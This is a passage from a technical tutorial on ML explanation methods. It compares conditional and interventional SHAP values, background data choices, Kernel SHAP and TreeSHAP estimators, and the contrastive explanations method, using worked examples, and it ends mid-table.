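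Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional averages. Because these are hard to calculate, they approximated them with interventional averages, which is justified if the features are independent. Janzing and colleagues think SHAP values should be defined with the interventional averages instead. They treat the model as a machine whose inputs cause its output. Entering a different x2 doesn't change x1, so the effect of x2 is zero. This argument concerns only the numbers fed into the program, so it doesn't require knowing how the features affect each other in the world.

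They also tested both versions on linear models, including some trained on smartphone movement data. They took the correct attribution to be the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean, and the interventional estimates came much closer to it than the conditional ones. This is weak evidence, because for a linear model that expression is the interventional Shapley value, so anyone who prefers conditional values would not accept it as the correct attribution.

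Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. The conditional method still gave nonzero attributions to the other seven. They warn that in a fairness review, these attributions could lead someone to conclude that a model uses a feature it ignores.

Conditional values can also have the wrong sign. In another of their examples, the model returns 100x + y, and the data consist of three equally common cases, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The conditional attribution of y is +16.1 for the input (1, 0) and −7.9 for (1, 1), even though raising y always raises the output. In these data y = 0 occurs only when x = 1, so y = 0 implies a high output.

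Estimating the conditional averages is also difficult. If no other row in the data shares any of the applicant's exact values, knowing any one feature leaves only the applicant's own row. Every feature then gets the same attribution, whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi note that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would cause this. Averaging over similar rows avoids the problem, but the attributions then depend on how similar the user requires the rows to be.

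### The case against interventional values

To calculate an interventional value, the software combines one person's known features with another person's values for the rest. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* objects to splicing data points this way. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional values in R and Python, warns that ignoring strong dependence can lead to misleading conclusions. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model with three features, the third of which is the product of the first two. Replacing the third feature alone produces rows that break this rule. The training data contained nothing like these rows, so the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary.

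In the copied-feature example, x1 and x2 are always equal, so a model that returns 5x1 − 4x2 gives the same output as the original model on every input that can occur. Yet its interventional attributions at (1, 1) are +2.5 and −2, instead of 0.5 and 0. These numbers describe the program correctly, but they depend entirely on how it treats inputs like (1, 0), which never occur. The conditional attributions are 0.25 for each feature in both models.

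Someone could deliberately exploit the artificial rows that SHAP creates. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated illegally on realistic inputs but behaved differently on these rows, so that the explanations looked fair.

Kumar and colleagues don't recommend conditional values either, partly because a redundant column can change the attributions of other features. Suppose a hospital records patient A's cough in two identical columns. When the four patterns were equally common, A's conditional values were −0.5 each for the fever and the cough. With the duplicate column, the fever gets −0.83 and each cough column gets −0.08. The predictions haven't changed, but the explanation now attributes most of A's low score to the fever.

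Some of their criticism applies to both versions. If a model multiplies several independent features that each average zero, all of them get equal attributions, even when one value is far larger than the others. They also describe a model with a single feature x that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, where the output is 2 − (x − 1)². For a person with x = 1, the output is already at its maximum, but the attribution of +2 might suggest that raising x would increase it further.

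### Does the right choice depend on the purpose?

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that each version suits a different purpose. Interventional values describe a particular model, while conditional values also reflect the correlations in the data. The researchers tested this with two experiments.

In the first, they trained a logistic regression model on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution and set them to their average values one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was close to guaranteed, because in logistic regression, setting a feature to its mean changes the log-odds by exactly that feature's interventional value, so no other ranking could lower them faster.

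The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes and trained a sparse linear model (a lasso) to predict it. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values. The lasso tends to select one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest, and conditional values spread the credit across the group. But interventional values did about as well when the model was an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

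Chen and colleagues also trained a model on US health survey data to predict death within five years. They left out body mass index, but it still received conditional attributions because it correlates with waist circumference and other features in the model. Sundararajan and Najmi would count this as an error. Chen and colleagues see a possible use for it, since a lender might exclude a protected characteristic while other features still carry much of the same information. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) similarly defends conditional values as a measure of the information each feature conveys.

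Both readings are reasonable, but a person who sees a bar labelled "body mass index" will probably think the model used body mass index. Interventional values therefore seem the better default for explaining one model's decision to an applicant. They are weakest when features are strongly dependent, and it would then be sensible to check how many of the spliced rows are impossible. Conditional values suit someone who wants to find proxies for an excluded feature, or who is more interested in the world than in a particular model.

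Neither version predicts what would happen if the applicant actually changed something, because a new job may alter income, debts and address together. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses knowledge of such causal links to separate a feature's direct effect on the prediction from its indirect effect through other features. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives up symmetry and averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If x2 causes x1 in the copied-feature example, x2 gets the full 0.5 and x1 gets nothing, although the model uses only x1. Kumar and colleagues regard this dependence on prior causal knowledge as a significant limitation.

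As a compromise, *RelShap* (2026) identifies relationships between columns, such as a postcode that determines the city, and fills in missing features with values consistent with those relationships.

The dispute continues, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) uses conditional values while accepting that they aren't the only defensible choice. It also reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for decision-tree models, use interventional values by default. TreeSHAP's other option estimates conditional averages from the number of training rows that reached each part of the tree. Kumar and colleagues point out that this option can't give credit to a feature that no tree uses, so it wouldn't have detected the body mass index correlation.

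### Choosing the background data

For a linear model, a feature's interventional value depends on the background only through that feature's mean. Suppose a credit score rises by 2 points for every 1,000 of income, and an applicant earns 30,000. Income's value is −20 if the mean income in the background is 40,000, and +10 if it is 25,000. A lender could get the first value by using all its past applicants as the background, and the second by using only those it rejected. For other models the whole distribution matters, and replacing the background with one average row can change the values.

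SHAP's documentation suggests using the whole training set as the background for small problems. For larger ones, it suggests a single reference row or a summary made by k-means, an algorithm that groups similar rows and represents each group by its centre. A smaller background reduces computation because SHAP runs the model on every background row for each coalition. Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, a guide to the version in the company's Alibi software, says that a warning appears above 300 rows. The software can then reduce the background automatically, using k-means for purely numerical data and a random subsample if the data include categories such as marital status. Seldon recommends trying several backgrounds before putting explanations into use.

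*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats the background data as part of what defines the SHAP values. A random sample of the training rows gives a noisy estimate of the values for the full training set. A k-means summary has its own Shapley values, and its centres may not resemble any real applicant. In the paper's experiments, k-means results varied less from run to run than those from random sampling, but they could be far from the values for the full data, so repeatability alone is a poor reason to choose k-means.

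The usual advice on how many background rows to use is fairly loose. *Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds* (2026), which explains a model of the background signal in a Hubble Space Telescope camera, used 250 rows and cites SHAP's documentation as recommending 100 to 1,000. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026) compared backgrounds of 50, 100, 150 and 200 rows for models of a cement substitute and found that the feature rankings barely changed.

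With 100 background rows, however, Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP twice on a loan applicant whom the model confidently rejected and got top-three lists with no feature in common. The first listed the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, while the second listed savings, checking account status and credit history. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the cement study, which averaged the size of each feature's attributions over a whole test set, so errors in single explanations could largely cancel out. Its result supports using 50 to 200 background rows for a global ranking. Someone explaining a single decision should test the background size on that decision by drawing a second sample and comparing the results.

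A larger sample doesn't help if it comes from the wrong population. According to *RelShap*, including test rows in the background makes a negligible difference when they resemble the training rows, but earlier research found that a skewed or manipulated background can substantially distort SHAP explanations. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) selects a separate background for each anomaly, using rows similar to it, and presents this as less arbitrary than a fixed baseline. As with patient A and the feverish ward, a feature that the anomaly shares with its neighbours will get little credit, even if it is unusual in the data as a whole.

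### Probability or log-odds

SHAP's attributions are in the units of the output the user chooses to explain. With a healthy person as the baseline, each of patient A's two symptoms gets +1 if the output is the score. If the output is 1 for "high" and 0 for "not high", each symptom gets 0, because either symptom alone would make the class high, but both together leave it the same as the healthy person's.

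For a classifier, the usual outputs to explain are the probability p and the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) adds a third, the final accept-or-reject decision, and examines whether explanations of the three agree. Log-odds suit models such as logistic regression, which add up their features' effects on that scale. Most readers find log-odds harder to interpret, since the same attribution can correspond to very different changes in probability. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but a probability of 95% only to 99.3%.

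The output scale can change an attribution's sign. Suppose a model has one feature, and the background consists of two applicants with default probabilities of 1% and 90%. A new applicant has a probability of 35%. The background average is 45.5%, so on the probability scale the feature gets −0.105 and appears to lower the risk. In log-odds, the two background applicants average −1.20 and the new applicant is at −0.62, so the feature gets +0.58 and appears to raise it.

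By default, SHAP's general-purpose explainer leaves the model's output as it is. Its "logit" setting converts probabilities to log-odds but, according to SHAP's documentation, averages the probabilities first. In this example, it would subtract the log-odds of the 45.5% average, −0.18, from −0.62 and give −0.44. Passing the model's log-odds directly to SHAP gives +0.58. Both results are in log-odds, so naming the scale doesn't show which method was used. Seldon's guide describes the conversion as happening before the averaging, which is a reason to check the starting value that the software returns. Here it would be −0.18 if the software averaged first and −1.20 if it converted first.

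## SHAP: estimating the values with a limited number of model calls

A model with M features has 2^M coalitions, because each feature is either known or missing. The exact Shapley values depend on the model's output for every coalition. The example of Patient A has two features and therefore four coalitions, but a model with 20 features has 1,048,576. With interventional values and 100 background rows, each coalition takes 100 model calls, so a single explanation would take about 105 million calls.

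Lundberg and Lee proposed Kernel SHAP to estimate the values from a small fraction of the coalitions. It works with any black-box model.

### Shapley values from a weighted regression

Like LIME, Kernel SHAP fits a linear surrogate to patterns of present and absent features, but it weights the patterns differently. A pattern with k of the M features present gets the weight

π = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

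where C(M, k) is the number of coalitions with k features. This formula is the Shapley kernel. Lundberg and Lee proved that a least-squares fit with these weights, over all coalitions and with no penalty, has the Shapley values as its coefficients.

When k is 0 or M, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. Sarpong and Commey explain that Kernel SHAP treats these two cases as hard constraints. The starting value must equal the output when nothing is known, and the attributions must add up to the rest of the prediction. A demonstration notebook from SHAP uses a weight of 10,000 instead.

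For patient A, with a healthy person as the baseline, the starting value is 0 and the two attributions must add up to 2. The two single-symptom coalitions each have a weight of ½ and an output of 5, so the regression minimises ½(5 − φ₁)² + ½(5 − φ₂)². This gives +1 for each symptom, the same result as averaging over orders. The surrogate then gives a single-symptom patient a score of 1 instead of 5, because the constraints prevent a better fit.

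With four features, the Shapley kernel and LIME's default kernel give these weights:

| Features present | Coalitions | Shapley kernel | LIME default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite | 0.41 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.125 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1 | infinite | 1.00 |

LIME's weights increase steadily as samples get closer to the input. The Shapley kernel is symmetric, so a pattern with one feature present counts as much as a pattern with one feature missing.

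SHAP can give the same values for two models that respond differently to small changes in the input. Suppose one model returns 1 only if all four features have the input's values, another returns 1 if at least one does, and both return 0 otherwise. Changing any one feature of the input takes the first model's output to 0 but leaves the second's at 1, yet SHAP gives every feature 0.25 in both models. If all patterns are equally common and there is no ridge penalty, LIME's default kernel gives every feature 0.17 in the first model and 0.09 in the second. LIME's values don't add up to the prediction, but they partly reflect how sensitive each model is to a small change. SHAP values describe the whole change from the background to the input, not just small changes near the input, so they are "local" only in the sense that they concern one prediction.

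### The settings of Kernel SHAP

According to SHAP's documentation, the library uses 2M + 2,048 coalitions by default for a model with M features. For 20 features, that is 2,088 coalitions, or 0.2% of all possible ones. With 100 background rows, they require 208,800 model calls. With up to 11 features, the default covers every coalition.

*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) describes how the library includes every coalition of a given size if the budget allows. For 20 features, the default budget covers the 40 coalitions that contain or lack exactly one feature and the 380 that contain or lack exactly two. The library draws the remaining 1,668 at random from more than a million others.

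A second setting, L1 regularization, uses the lasso to select features. A plain lasso fit would shrink the attributions, so they would no longer add up to the prediction. The library instead uses a "debiased" lasso, which selects the features first and then refits them without the penalty. The attributions then add up correctly unless the penalty is strong enough to remove every feature.

The values can add up to the correct total even when individual values are wrong. Since version 0.47.0, which SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date to March 2025, SHAP has kept only ten features by default. Suppose a score adds one point for each of 20 features that is present, and the explained case has all 20 while the background has none. Each feature's Shapley value is 1. With the default setting, ten features get zero and the other ten share the 20 points, so they average 2 each. Even with 11 features,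 where the limit on model calls is high enough to evaluate every coalition, one feature has to get zero.

The previous default, "auto", selected features only if the sample covered less than 20% of the coalitions, and used a statistical criterion (AIC) to choose how many to keep. With the default budget, this affected models with 14 or more features. Seldon's guide and the documentation of RAPIDS, a version for graphics processors, still list "auto" as the default, so the same call can give different explanations in different packages. For a decision about one person, it seems safer to turn selection off and shorten the list afterwards if necessary. In Seldon's version, a value of 0 turns it off. Anyone who does this should check that the budget is large enough for the number of features.

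Lundberg and Lee made the case for selecting features in the original paper, where they compared Kernel SHAP with LIME and an earlier sampling method on two decision trees. One tree used all 10 of its features, and the other used only 3 of 100. They repeated each estimate 200 times at each sample size and plotted the spread for one feature. Kernel SHAP needed fewer model calls than the earlier sampling method to reach the same accuracy, particularly with regularization. LIME's values could differ markedly from the Shapley values. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest because it covered one input per model and exact methods exist for trees.

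Replacing 1,000 background rows with 50 k-means centres cuts the number of model calls to a twentieth. Seldon's version weights each centre by the number of rows in its cluster, but the summary still introduces an error that sampling more coalitions can't remove. 208,800 model calls are enough to evaluate 2,088 coalitions with 100 background rows, or 20,880 coalitions with 10, which estimates the SHAP values more precisely but for a cruder background.

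A categorical column such as marital status often reaches the model as several yes-no columns. If Kernel SHAP treats these separately, it can create a person who is both married and divorced. Seldon's software can group the columns into one feature, which also reduces M. It can instead explain each column separately and add up the results, but this takes longer and doesn't generally give the same value.

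### Estimating the sampling error

Kernel SHAP forces the attributions to add up to the correct total even when it uses few coalitions, so a correct total doesn't show that the individual attributions are precise. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) proposed a way to measure the error during a run. While computing the main estimate, the software also calculates several independent estimates from small batches of coalitions. It then takes the standard deviation of these estimates and scales it to the full sample size.

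One suggested rule is to stop sampling when the largest standard deviation among the estimated attributions falls below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions. The variance is inversely proportional to the number of coalitions sampled, so the length of the run can also be predicted. If estimates from batches of 500 coalitions have a standard deviation equal to 4% of the gap, 2,000 coalitions should bring it down to 2%, and about 8,000 should bring it down to 1%.

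The R package kernelshap, from ModelOriented, has such a check built in and continues until the standard errors are small enough. By default, it calculates exact values for up to eight features. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (Aanes, 2026) describes two other error estimates based on the bootstrap, which resamples the coalitions already drawn. SHAP's own Kernel SHAP function returns only the values, so a Python user would have to repeat the run and compare the results.

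These error estimates treat the background sample as fixed, so a narrow confidence interval would not have shown that the loan applicant's two top-three lists depended on the choice of sample.

### Better ways to sample

Covert and Lee also introduced paired sampling, in which the software follows each coalition with its complement. For example, after running the model with only income and age known, it runs the model with everything except income and age known. They explained 100 predictions on each of four datasets, and ordinary Kernel SHAP needed between 2.5 and 13.7 times as many samples as the paired version to reach the same error, with an average of about nine times. They also tested a version of Kernel SHAP with no statistical bias, which without pairing needed at least 90 times as many samples as the paired original. Removing the original's tiny bias wasn't worth the extra variance.

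For several years nobody could fully explain why pairing worked so well. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, proved that paired Kernel SHAP gives exactly the same estimates as a surrogate with an extra term for every pair of features. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, then found a more general reason. Shapley values depend only on the difference between each coalition's output and its complement's:

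½ [ v(S) − v(everything not in S) ]

Paired sampling separates this difference from the rest of the model's behaviour, which would otherwise only add noise.

The result also shows that a SHAP value leaves out much of a model's behavior. Patient A's two single-symptom coalitions are complements with equal outputs, so their outputs cancel in the SHAP values. If a single symptom scored 50 instead of 5, removing A's cough would raise the score by 48 instead of 3, but both of A's SHAP values would still be +1. The two four-feature models above get identical explanations for the same reason.

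Pairing doesn't help every estimator. *Adalina* (2026) derives exactly when pairing lowers the error of the estimators it studies. The SHAP library already uses pairing in Kernel SHAP, so Kernel SHAP users get most of this benefit without changing anything.

With 20 features, if coalitions were drawn in proportion to the Shapley kernel, about 30% of the draws would come from the 40 coalitions that contain only one feature or lack only one. Musco and Witter's method, Leverage SHAP, instead picks a size at random, with all sizes equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size. They derived this rule from leverage scores, a standard measure of how much each row matters to a regression. They also proved that a number of coalitions roughly proportional to M log M is enough for a nearly optimal fit.

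Across eight datasets, Leverage SHAP's error was about half that of the Kernel SHAP version in the SHAP library. On the Communities dataset, with ten coalitions per feature, the median relative squared error was 0.088 for basic Kernel SHAP, 0.016 for the library's version and 0.009 for Leverage SHAP. After taking square roots, these are errors of about 30%, 13% and 10% of the overall size of the attributions. The library's existing improvements therefore reduced the error more than Leverage SHAP's new sampling rule did.

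More recent estimators replace the linear surrogate. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) presents Regression MSR, which trains an ensemble of trees on the sampled coalitions and calculates the ensemble's Shapley values exactly. The method then uses the ensemble's errors on those coalitions to correct these values. Its error was up to 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's and up to 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. With few samples, however, the trees fit poorly and Kernel SHAP is more accurate.

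PolySHAP adds terms for combinations of features, but the number of terms soon becomes too large to fit. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* introduces OddSHAP, which keeps only terms that can affect the Shapley values and uses a tree model to find the important ones. The paper compares 11 estimators on eight tasks, with about 100 coalitions per feature. The table gives the mean squared error for four of the tasks and the average rank over all eight. Permutation sampling, the simplest method listed, averages each feature's contribution over random orders of the features. The units differ between tasks, so errors can be compared only within a column.

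| Estimator | DistilBERT, 14 features | Cancer, 30 | NHANES, 79 | Crime, 101 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00062 | 0.00011 | 0.0035 | 2.7 | 5.62 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000077 | 0.000032 | 0.00062 | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| Regression MSR | 0.000031 | 0.00030 | 0.00024 | 0.56 | 2.62 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000046 | 0.0000042 | 0.000058 | 0.13 | 1.50 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank, although Regression MSR was more accurate on DistilBERT, a small language model. On the cancer data, Regression MSR's error was about nine times Leverage SHAP's. These budgets are also large. The crime task used 11,126 coalitions, about five times the SHAP library's default for that number of features, so the ranking may not hold at the default. *ShaplEIG* (2026) instead chooses each new coalition based on the outputs so far, which could suit models that are slow or expensive to run.

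### When sampling is unnecessary

Linear SHAP needs no sampling, because a linear model's interventional values follow from its coefficients and the background means. Lundberg and Lee's paper gives the model's intercept as the starting value, but that is correct only if every feature has a mean of zero. Otherwise the starting value must be the average prediction, or the starting value and the attributions won't sum to the model's prediction.

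TreeSHAP calculates exact values for decision trees and ensembles of trees. The path to any leaf tests only a few features, so it can compute each leaf's contribution from those features alone and add up the results. It needs access to the trees, so it can't explain a model that is available only through an online service.

According to SHAP's documentation, the "auto" setting, added in version 0.47, uses the interventional value function if the user supplies background data. Otherwise it uses the path-dependent one, which is based on training-row counts. The Python package shapiq uses the path-dependent option by default. A user who leaves out the background data may therefore get a different kind of explanation without noticing.

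Path-dependent values can depend on the order of the tree's splits, although they are often described as conditional. Suppose the fever and cough model is a tree that splits on fever first, and its training data contain ten patients: four with neither symptom, one with only a fever, one with only a cough and four with both. The average score is 1.8. If only the fever is known, the software follows the fever branch and averages over the five patients there, which gives 2.6, the true conditional average. If only the cough is known, the software averages over both fever branches. It gives them equal weight, although four of the five coughing patients have a fever, and gets 3.5, the interventional average.

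Patient A's attributions are then −0.35 for the fever and +0.55 for the cough. If the tree split on cough first, these values would swap, even though every prediction would be the same. Interventional values with these ten patients as the background are +0.1 for each symptom, and the true conditional values are the same. It therefore seems safer to supply a background and specify the interventional option.

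The default output scale varies too. TreeSHAP explains log-odds for an XGBoost classifier but probabilities for a scikit-learn random forest. Explaining an XGBoost model's probabilities requires the interventional option. A faster approximate mode considers only one order of the features and gives too much weight to splits low in the tree.

TreeSHAP doesn't force its attributions to add up, so checking their total is useful, and the software does this by default when explaining the model's raw output. Exact methods can still have bugs. SHAP's release notes for version 0.47.1 list a fix for incorrect values when tree models from newer scikit-learn versions had missing data, so the version number is worth recording even when the calculation involves no sampling.

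## Running the contrastive explanations method and choosing its settings

The contrastive explanations method searches for a pertinent positive, a minimal part of the input that is enough by itself to keep the predicted class. It also searches for a pertinent negative, a minimal addition that would change the class. Dhurandhar and colleagues set up each search as a minimisation problem.

### What the two searches minimise

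For a pertinent negative, let x be the input and δ the addition. The method looks for the δ that minimises

c · L + β · Σ|δᵢ| + Σδᵢ² + γ · ‖(x + δ) − AE(x + δ)‖²

where

L = max( score of the predicted class − highest score of any other class, −κ )

and both scores are the model's outputs for the changed input, x + δ. L is positive for as long as the model still predicts the original class. It falls as another class catches up and stops falling once that class leads by κ, so the search gains nothing by pushing further. The weight c decides how much L counts against the penalties.

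The next two terms form the elastic net, which combines the lasso's penalty on absolute values, weighted by β, with the squared penalty of ridge regression. The lasso penalty keeps the list of added features short, and the squared penalty discourages large changes. In the last term, AE is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress training examples and rebuild them. It rebuilds inputs well if they resemble the training data and badly if they don't, so this term penalises results unlike that data. Dhurandhar and colleagues set γ to zero when they have no accurate autoencoder.

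For a pertinent positive, δ is the part of the input that the search keeps, and the model scores δ on its own. L now subtracts the other way round:

L = max( highest score of any other class − score of the predicted class, −κ )

The elastic net penalises the size of the part kept, and the autoencoder term compares δ with its own reconstruction.

The search for a pertinent negative may only add to the input. If it could also erase parts of the input, the class might change because of what it erased, and the absence of an added stroke would only partly explain why a digit was classified as a 3. A pertinent positive may only keep parts of the input, because anything added would not be evidence found in the input.

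The search for a pertinent negative closely resembles an adversarial attack, which alters an input slightly to make the model misclassify it. Dhurandhar and colleagues adapted their method from algorithms for such attacks, and Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.cem*, which implements the method in Alibi, still calls the class term the "attack loss". An attack can add to the input and remove from it at the same time, whereas a pertinent negative only adds. Pertinent positives have no counterpart among attacks because they keep the class the same.

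Even when the search can only add pixels, it can scatter faint ones that change the network's prediction while a person still sees a 3. The autoencoder term, weighted by γ, discourages such results. If γ is zero, an adversarial example that only adds pixels counts as a valid pertinent negative.

### How the search runs

Dhurandhar and colleagues use FISTA (the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm), which copes well with penalties on absolute values. It starts with δ at zero and repeats four operations:

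1. Adjust δ slightly in the direction that most lowers the total, leaving out the β term.
2. Move every element of δ towards zero by β, and set it to zero if it was smaller than β.
3. Undo any change that breaks the add-only or keep-only rule.
4. Carry on a little further in the direction of the last move, which speeds up the search.

After 1,000 steps, the software takes the δ with the smallest elastic-net penalty among those that met the class condition. It then changes c and starts again. If no δ met the condition, it multiplies c by 10. If one did, it lowers c to give the penalties more weight, which may lead to a smaller δ.

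*CEM MNIST*, a worked example for IBM's version of the software, prints a log of this process for a handwritten 3 that looks rather like a 5. In the search for a pertinent positive, c = 10 was too low and the software kept no pixels. It then succeeded at 100, 55, 32.5 and 21.25, kept no pixels at 15.6 or 18.4, and finally tried 19.8 and 19.1.

The pertinent negative was easier to find. Every search succeeded, so the software halved c each time and ended at 0.04. But there is little sign in the log that these searches converged on a minimum. In the first search, the total rose from 117 at the start to 5,731 at step 500, when the squared pixel changes added up to 295 in an image of 784 pixels. The result was usable because the software had saved a smaller change from another step. "Minimal" therefore means the smallest change the search found, and a longer or different search might find a smaller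 one.

The table compares the settings of the 2018 paper, Alibi's defaults in Seldon's *alibi.explainers.cem module*, and IBM's example.

| Setting | 2018 paper | Alibi default | IBM example |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ (required lead) | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| β (sparsity) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| γ (autoencoder) | 0 or 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Starting value of c | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| Values of c tried | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Steps per value of c | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

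Seldon's *CEM*, a guide to the Alibi version, reports the paper's κ. The other settings need more care than the starting value of c, which should matter little because the search can reach any reasonable value within a few rounds.

κ is in the units of the model's scores. IBM's example uses the network's raw scores, and its pertinent negative gives "5" a lead of 10.2 over "3", just above the required 10. Alibi expects probabilities, which can't differ by more than 1, so a κ of 10 copied from IBM's example would make every search fail.

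β and the squared term depend on the scale of the features. If a table records income in euros, a change of 1,000 adds 1,000,000 to the penalty, while one more dependant adds about 1. The search would then leave income alone however much it mattered to the model. Seldon's *Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) applied to Iris dataset* standardises its flower measurements first, which avoids this problem. Alibi's default range for each feature runs from −10 billion to 10 billion, so a user who doesn't narrow it may get a pertinent negative with an impossible age.

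Comparing settings within one session can also mislead. According to Seldon, Alibi keeps the settings of the first explainer created, even if the user then creates another with different ones. Someone who tries three values of β without clearing TensorFlow's memory may get three results for the first value and conclude that β makes no difference. Seldon recommends testing the defaults on each new application, since they come from a few simple examples.

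The method needs little computation when the software has access to the network's gradients. For a model available only as a prediction function, Alibi estimates the gradients by slightly raising and lowering each feature. With 20 features and the default settings, this can take about 800,000 model evaluations, roughly four times as many as Kernel SHAP's default with 100 background rows.

### Patients B and A

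Patient B has a fever, no cough and a score of 5. A score of 4 or more counts as high, so the score minus 4 can serve as the lead of "high" over "not high". Suppose the search changes only whole symptoms, "no" means absent, β is 0.1 and κ is 0. The penalty for adding or keeping one symptom is then 0.1 + 1 = 1.1.

| Search | Candidate | Score | Class term | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
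| Pertinent negative | add nothing | 5 | c | 0 | c |
| Pertinent negative | add a cough | 2 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Pertinent positive | keep nothing | 0 | 4c | 0 | 4c |
| Pertinent positive | keep the fever | 5 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The search keeps the fever once c exceeds 0.275, and adds the cough only once c exceeds 1.1. With the paper's schedule, both searches fail at c = 0.1, the fever search first succeeds at c = 1, and the cough search first succeeds at c = 10. Alibi starts at c = 10, so it finds both at its first value. The resulting explanation is that B's class is high because a fever is present and a cough is absent.

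This is a better account of B than LIME's at its default width or SHAP's with a healthy baseline, neither of which attributed any of the score to the absence of a cough. But the contrastive explanation has no numbers, so it doesn't show that a cough would lower the score by 3. It also depends on κ, because a cough takes the score only 2 points below the threshold. With κ above 2, the software would report that B has no pertinent negative.

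The real algorithm changes features in small steps, which suits pixel values better than symptoms that are either present or absent. If a cough could take any value t between 0 and 1, and the score followed the LIME section's formula with a combined term, B's score would be 5 − 3t. The search would stop at a t slightly above 1/3, which doesn't correspond to either having a cough or not having one. Seldon's guide therefore recommends Alibi's version for images and for tables without categorical features.

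Patient A, whose class is "not high", has no pertinent negative, because there is no symptom left to add. The pertinent positive is empty, because a patient with no symptoms is also "not high", so the search keeps none of A's symptoms. The method therefore gives no explanation for A, although losing either symptom would change the class to high. Counterfactual methods, which allow changes in either direction, would find these changes.

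### The no-information value

These results all depend on treating "no" as absent. In general, a feature counts as absent when it is at its no-information value. A pertinent positive may only move features towards that value, and a pertinent negative may only move them away from it. Changing the value changes the explanation, even for the same model and patient.

| Patient who counts as "no information" | B: positive | B: negative | A: positive | A: negative |
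|---|---|---|---|---|
| No symptoms | fever | a cough | nothing | none exists |
| Fever only | nothing | a cough, or losing the fever | cough | losing the fever |
| Both symptoms | absence of a cough | losing the fever | nothing | losing either symptom |

The middle row suits the ward where everyone has a fever. Patient A then gets a full explanation: the class is "not high" because A has a cough and hasn't lost the fever.

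Dhurandhar and colleagues took zero as the no-information value in 2018. Zero had a natural meaning in all three of their datasets, as a black pixel, a warning sign that an invoice didn't trigger, or a pair of brain regions with no correlated activity. It can fail badly on other data, and even on digit images if the user rescales them. Seldon's *Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) applied to MNIST* uses images with values from −0.5 (black) to 0.5 (white), so zero is mid-grey. If zero were the no-information value, black and white would be equally far from it. A black pixel could not move any further away, so the search could never draw a new stroke on the background. Seldon sets the value to −1, below the darkest pixel, so that any brightening counts as an addition.

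Alibi requires a no-information value to run. The user can supply one for each feature or have Alibi compute the median or mean from training data. Seldon calls the automatic choice naive and stresses the importance of knowing the field. The source code includes a note about a possible future option, which is to use a value about equally far from all the classes.

For pertinent positives, Alibi's code subtracts the changed input from the original and runs the model on the difference. A feature that the search drops therefore enters the model as zero, even if its no-information value is not zero. Suppose an applicant earns 50,000 and the median is 30,000. Moving the income to the median leaves a difference of 20,000, so the model scores the applicant as if they earned 20,000. Shifting each feature beforehand so that its no-information value is zero solves this problem.

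The same arithmetic gives the digits a mid-grey background. This seems to matter, since the autoencoder penalty in IBM's log was about 28 times higher for the empty pertinent positive than for the almost unchanged digit.

### The original experiments

Dhurandhar and colleagues first explained predictions from a network that recognised 99.4% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard image set. For one 3, the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top that would turn it into a 5. For a 4, it was a line that closed the top to make a 9. With the autoencoder, both kinds of explanation looked more natural and were easier to recognise, but they were less minimal because they used more pixels. Without it, the pertinent positive for one 2 was only a small part of the tail, which was enough for the network but of little use to a reader.

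"Explanations based on the Missing" compares the contrastive method's pictures of digits with those from LIME and from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a network's score back through its layers to the pixels. LIME marked most of each digit as relevant because its patches were large. Nobody rated the pictures, so they illustrate the method but don't test it.

The second experiment did use raters. A large corporation had a year's data on millions of invoices, which its approval team had labelled low, medium or high risk. The researchers trained a network that reached 91.6% accuracy and picked 15 invoices from each predicted risk level. Experts judged whether each explanation was suitable.

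| Method | Acceptable positives | Acceptable negatives |
|---|---|---|
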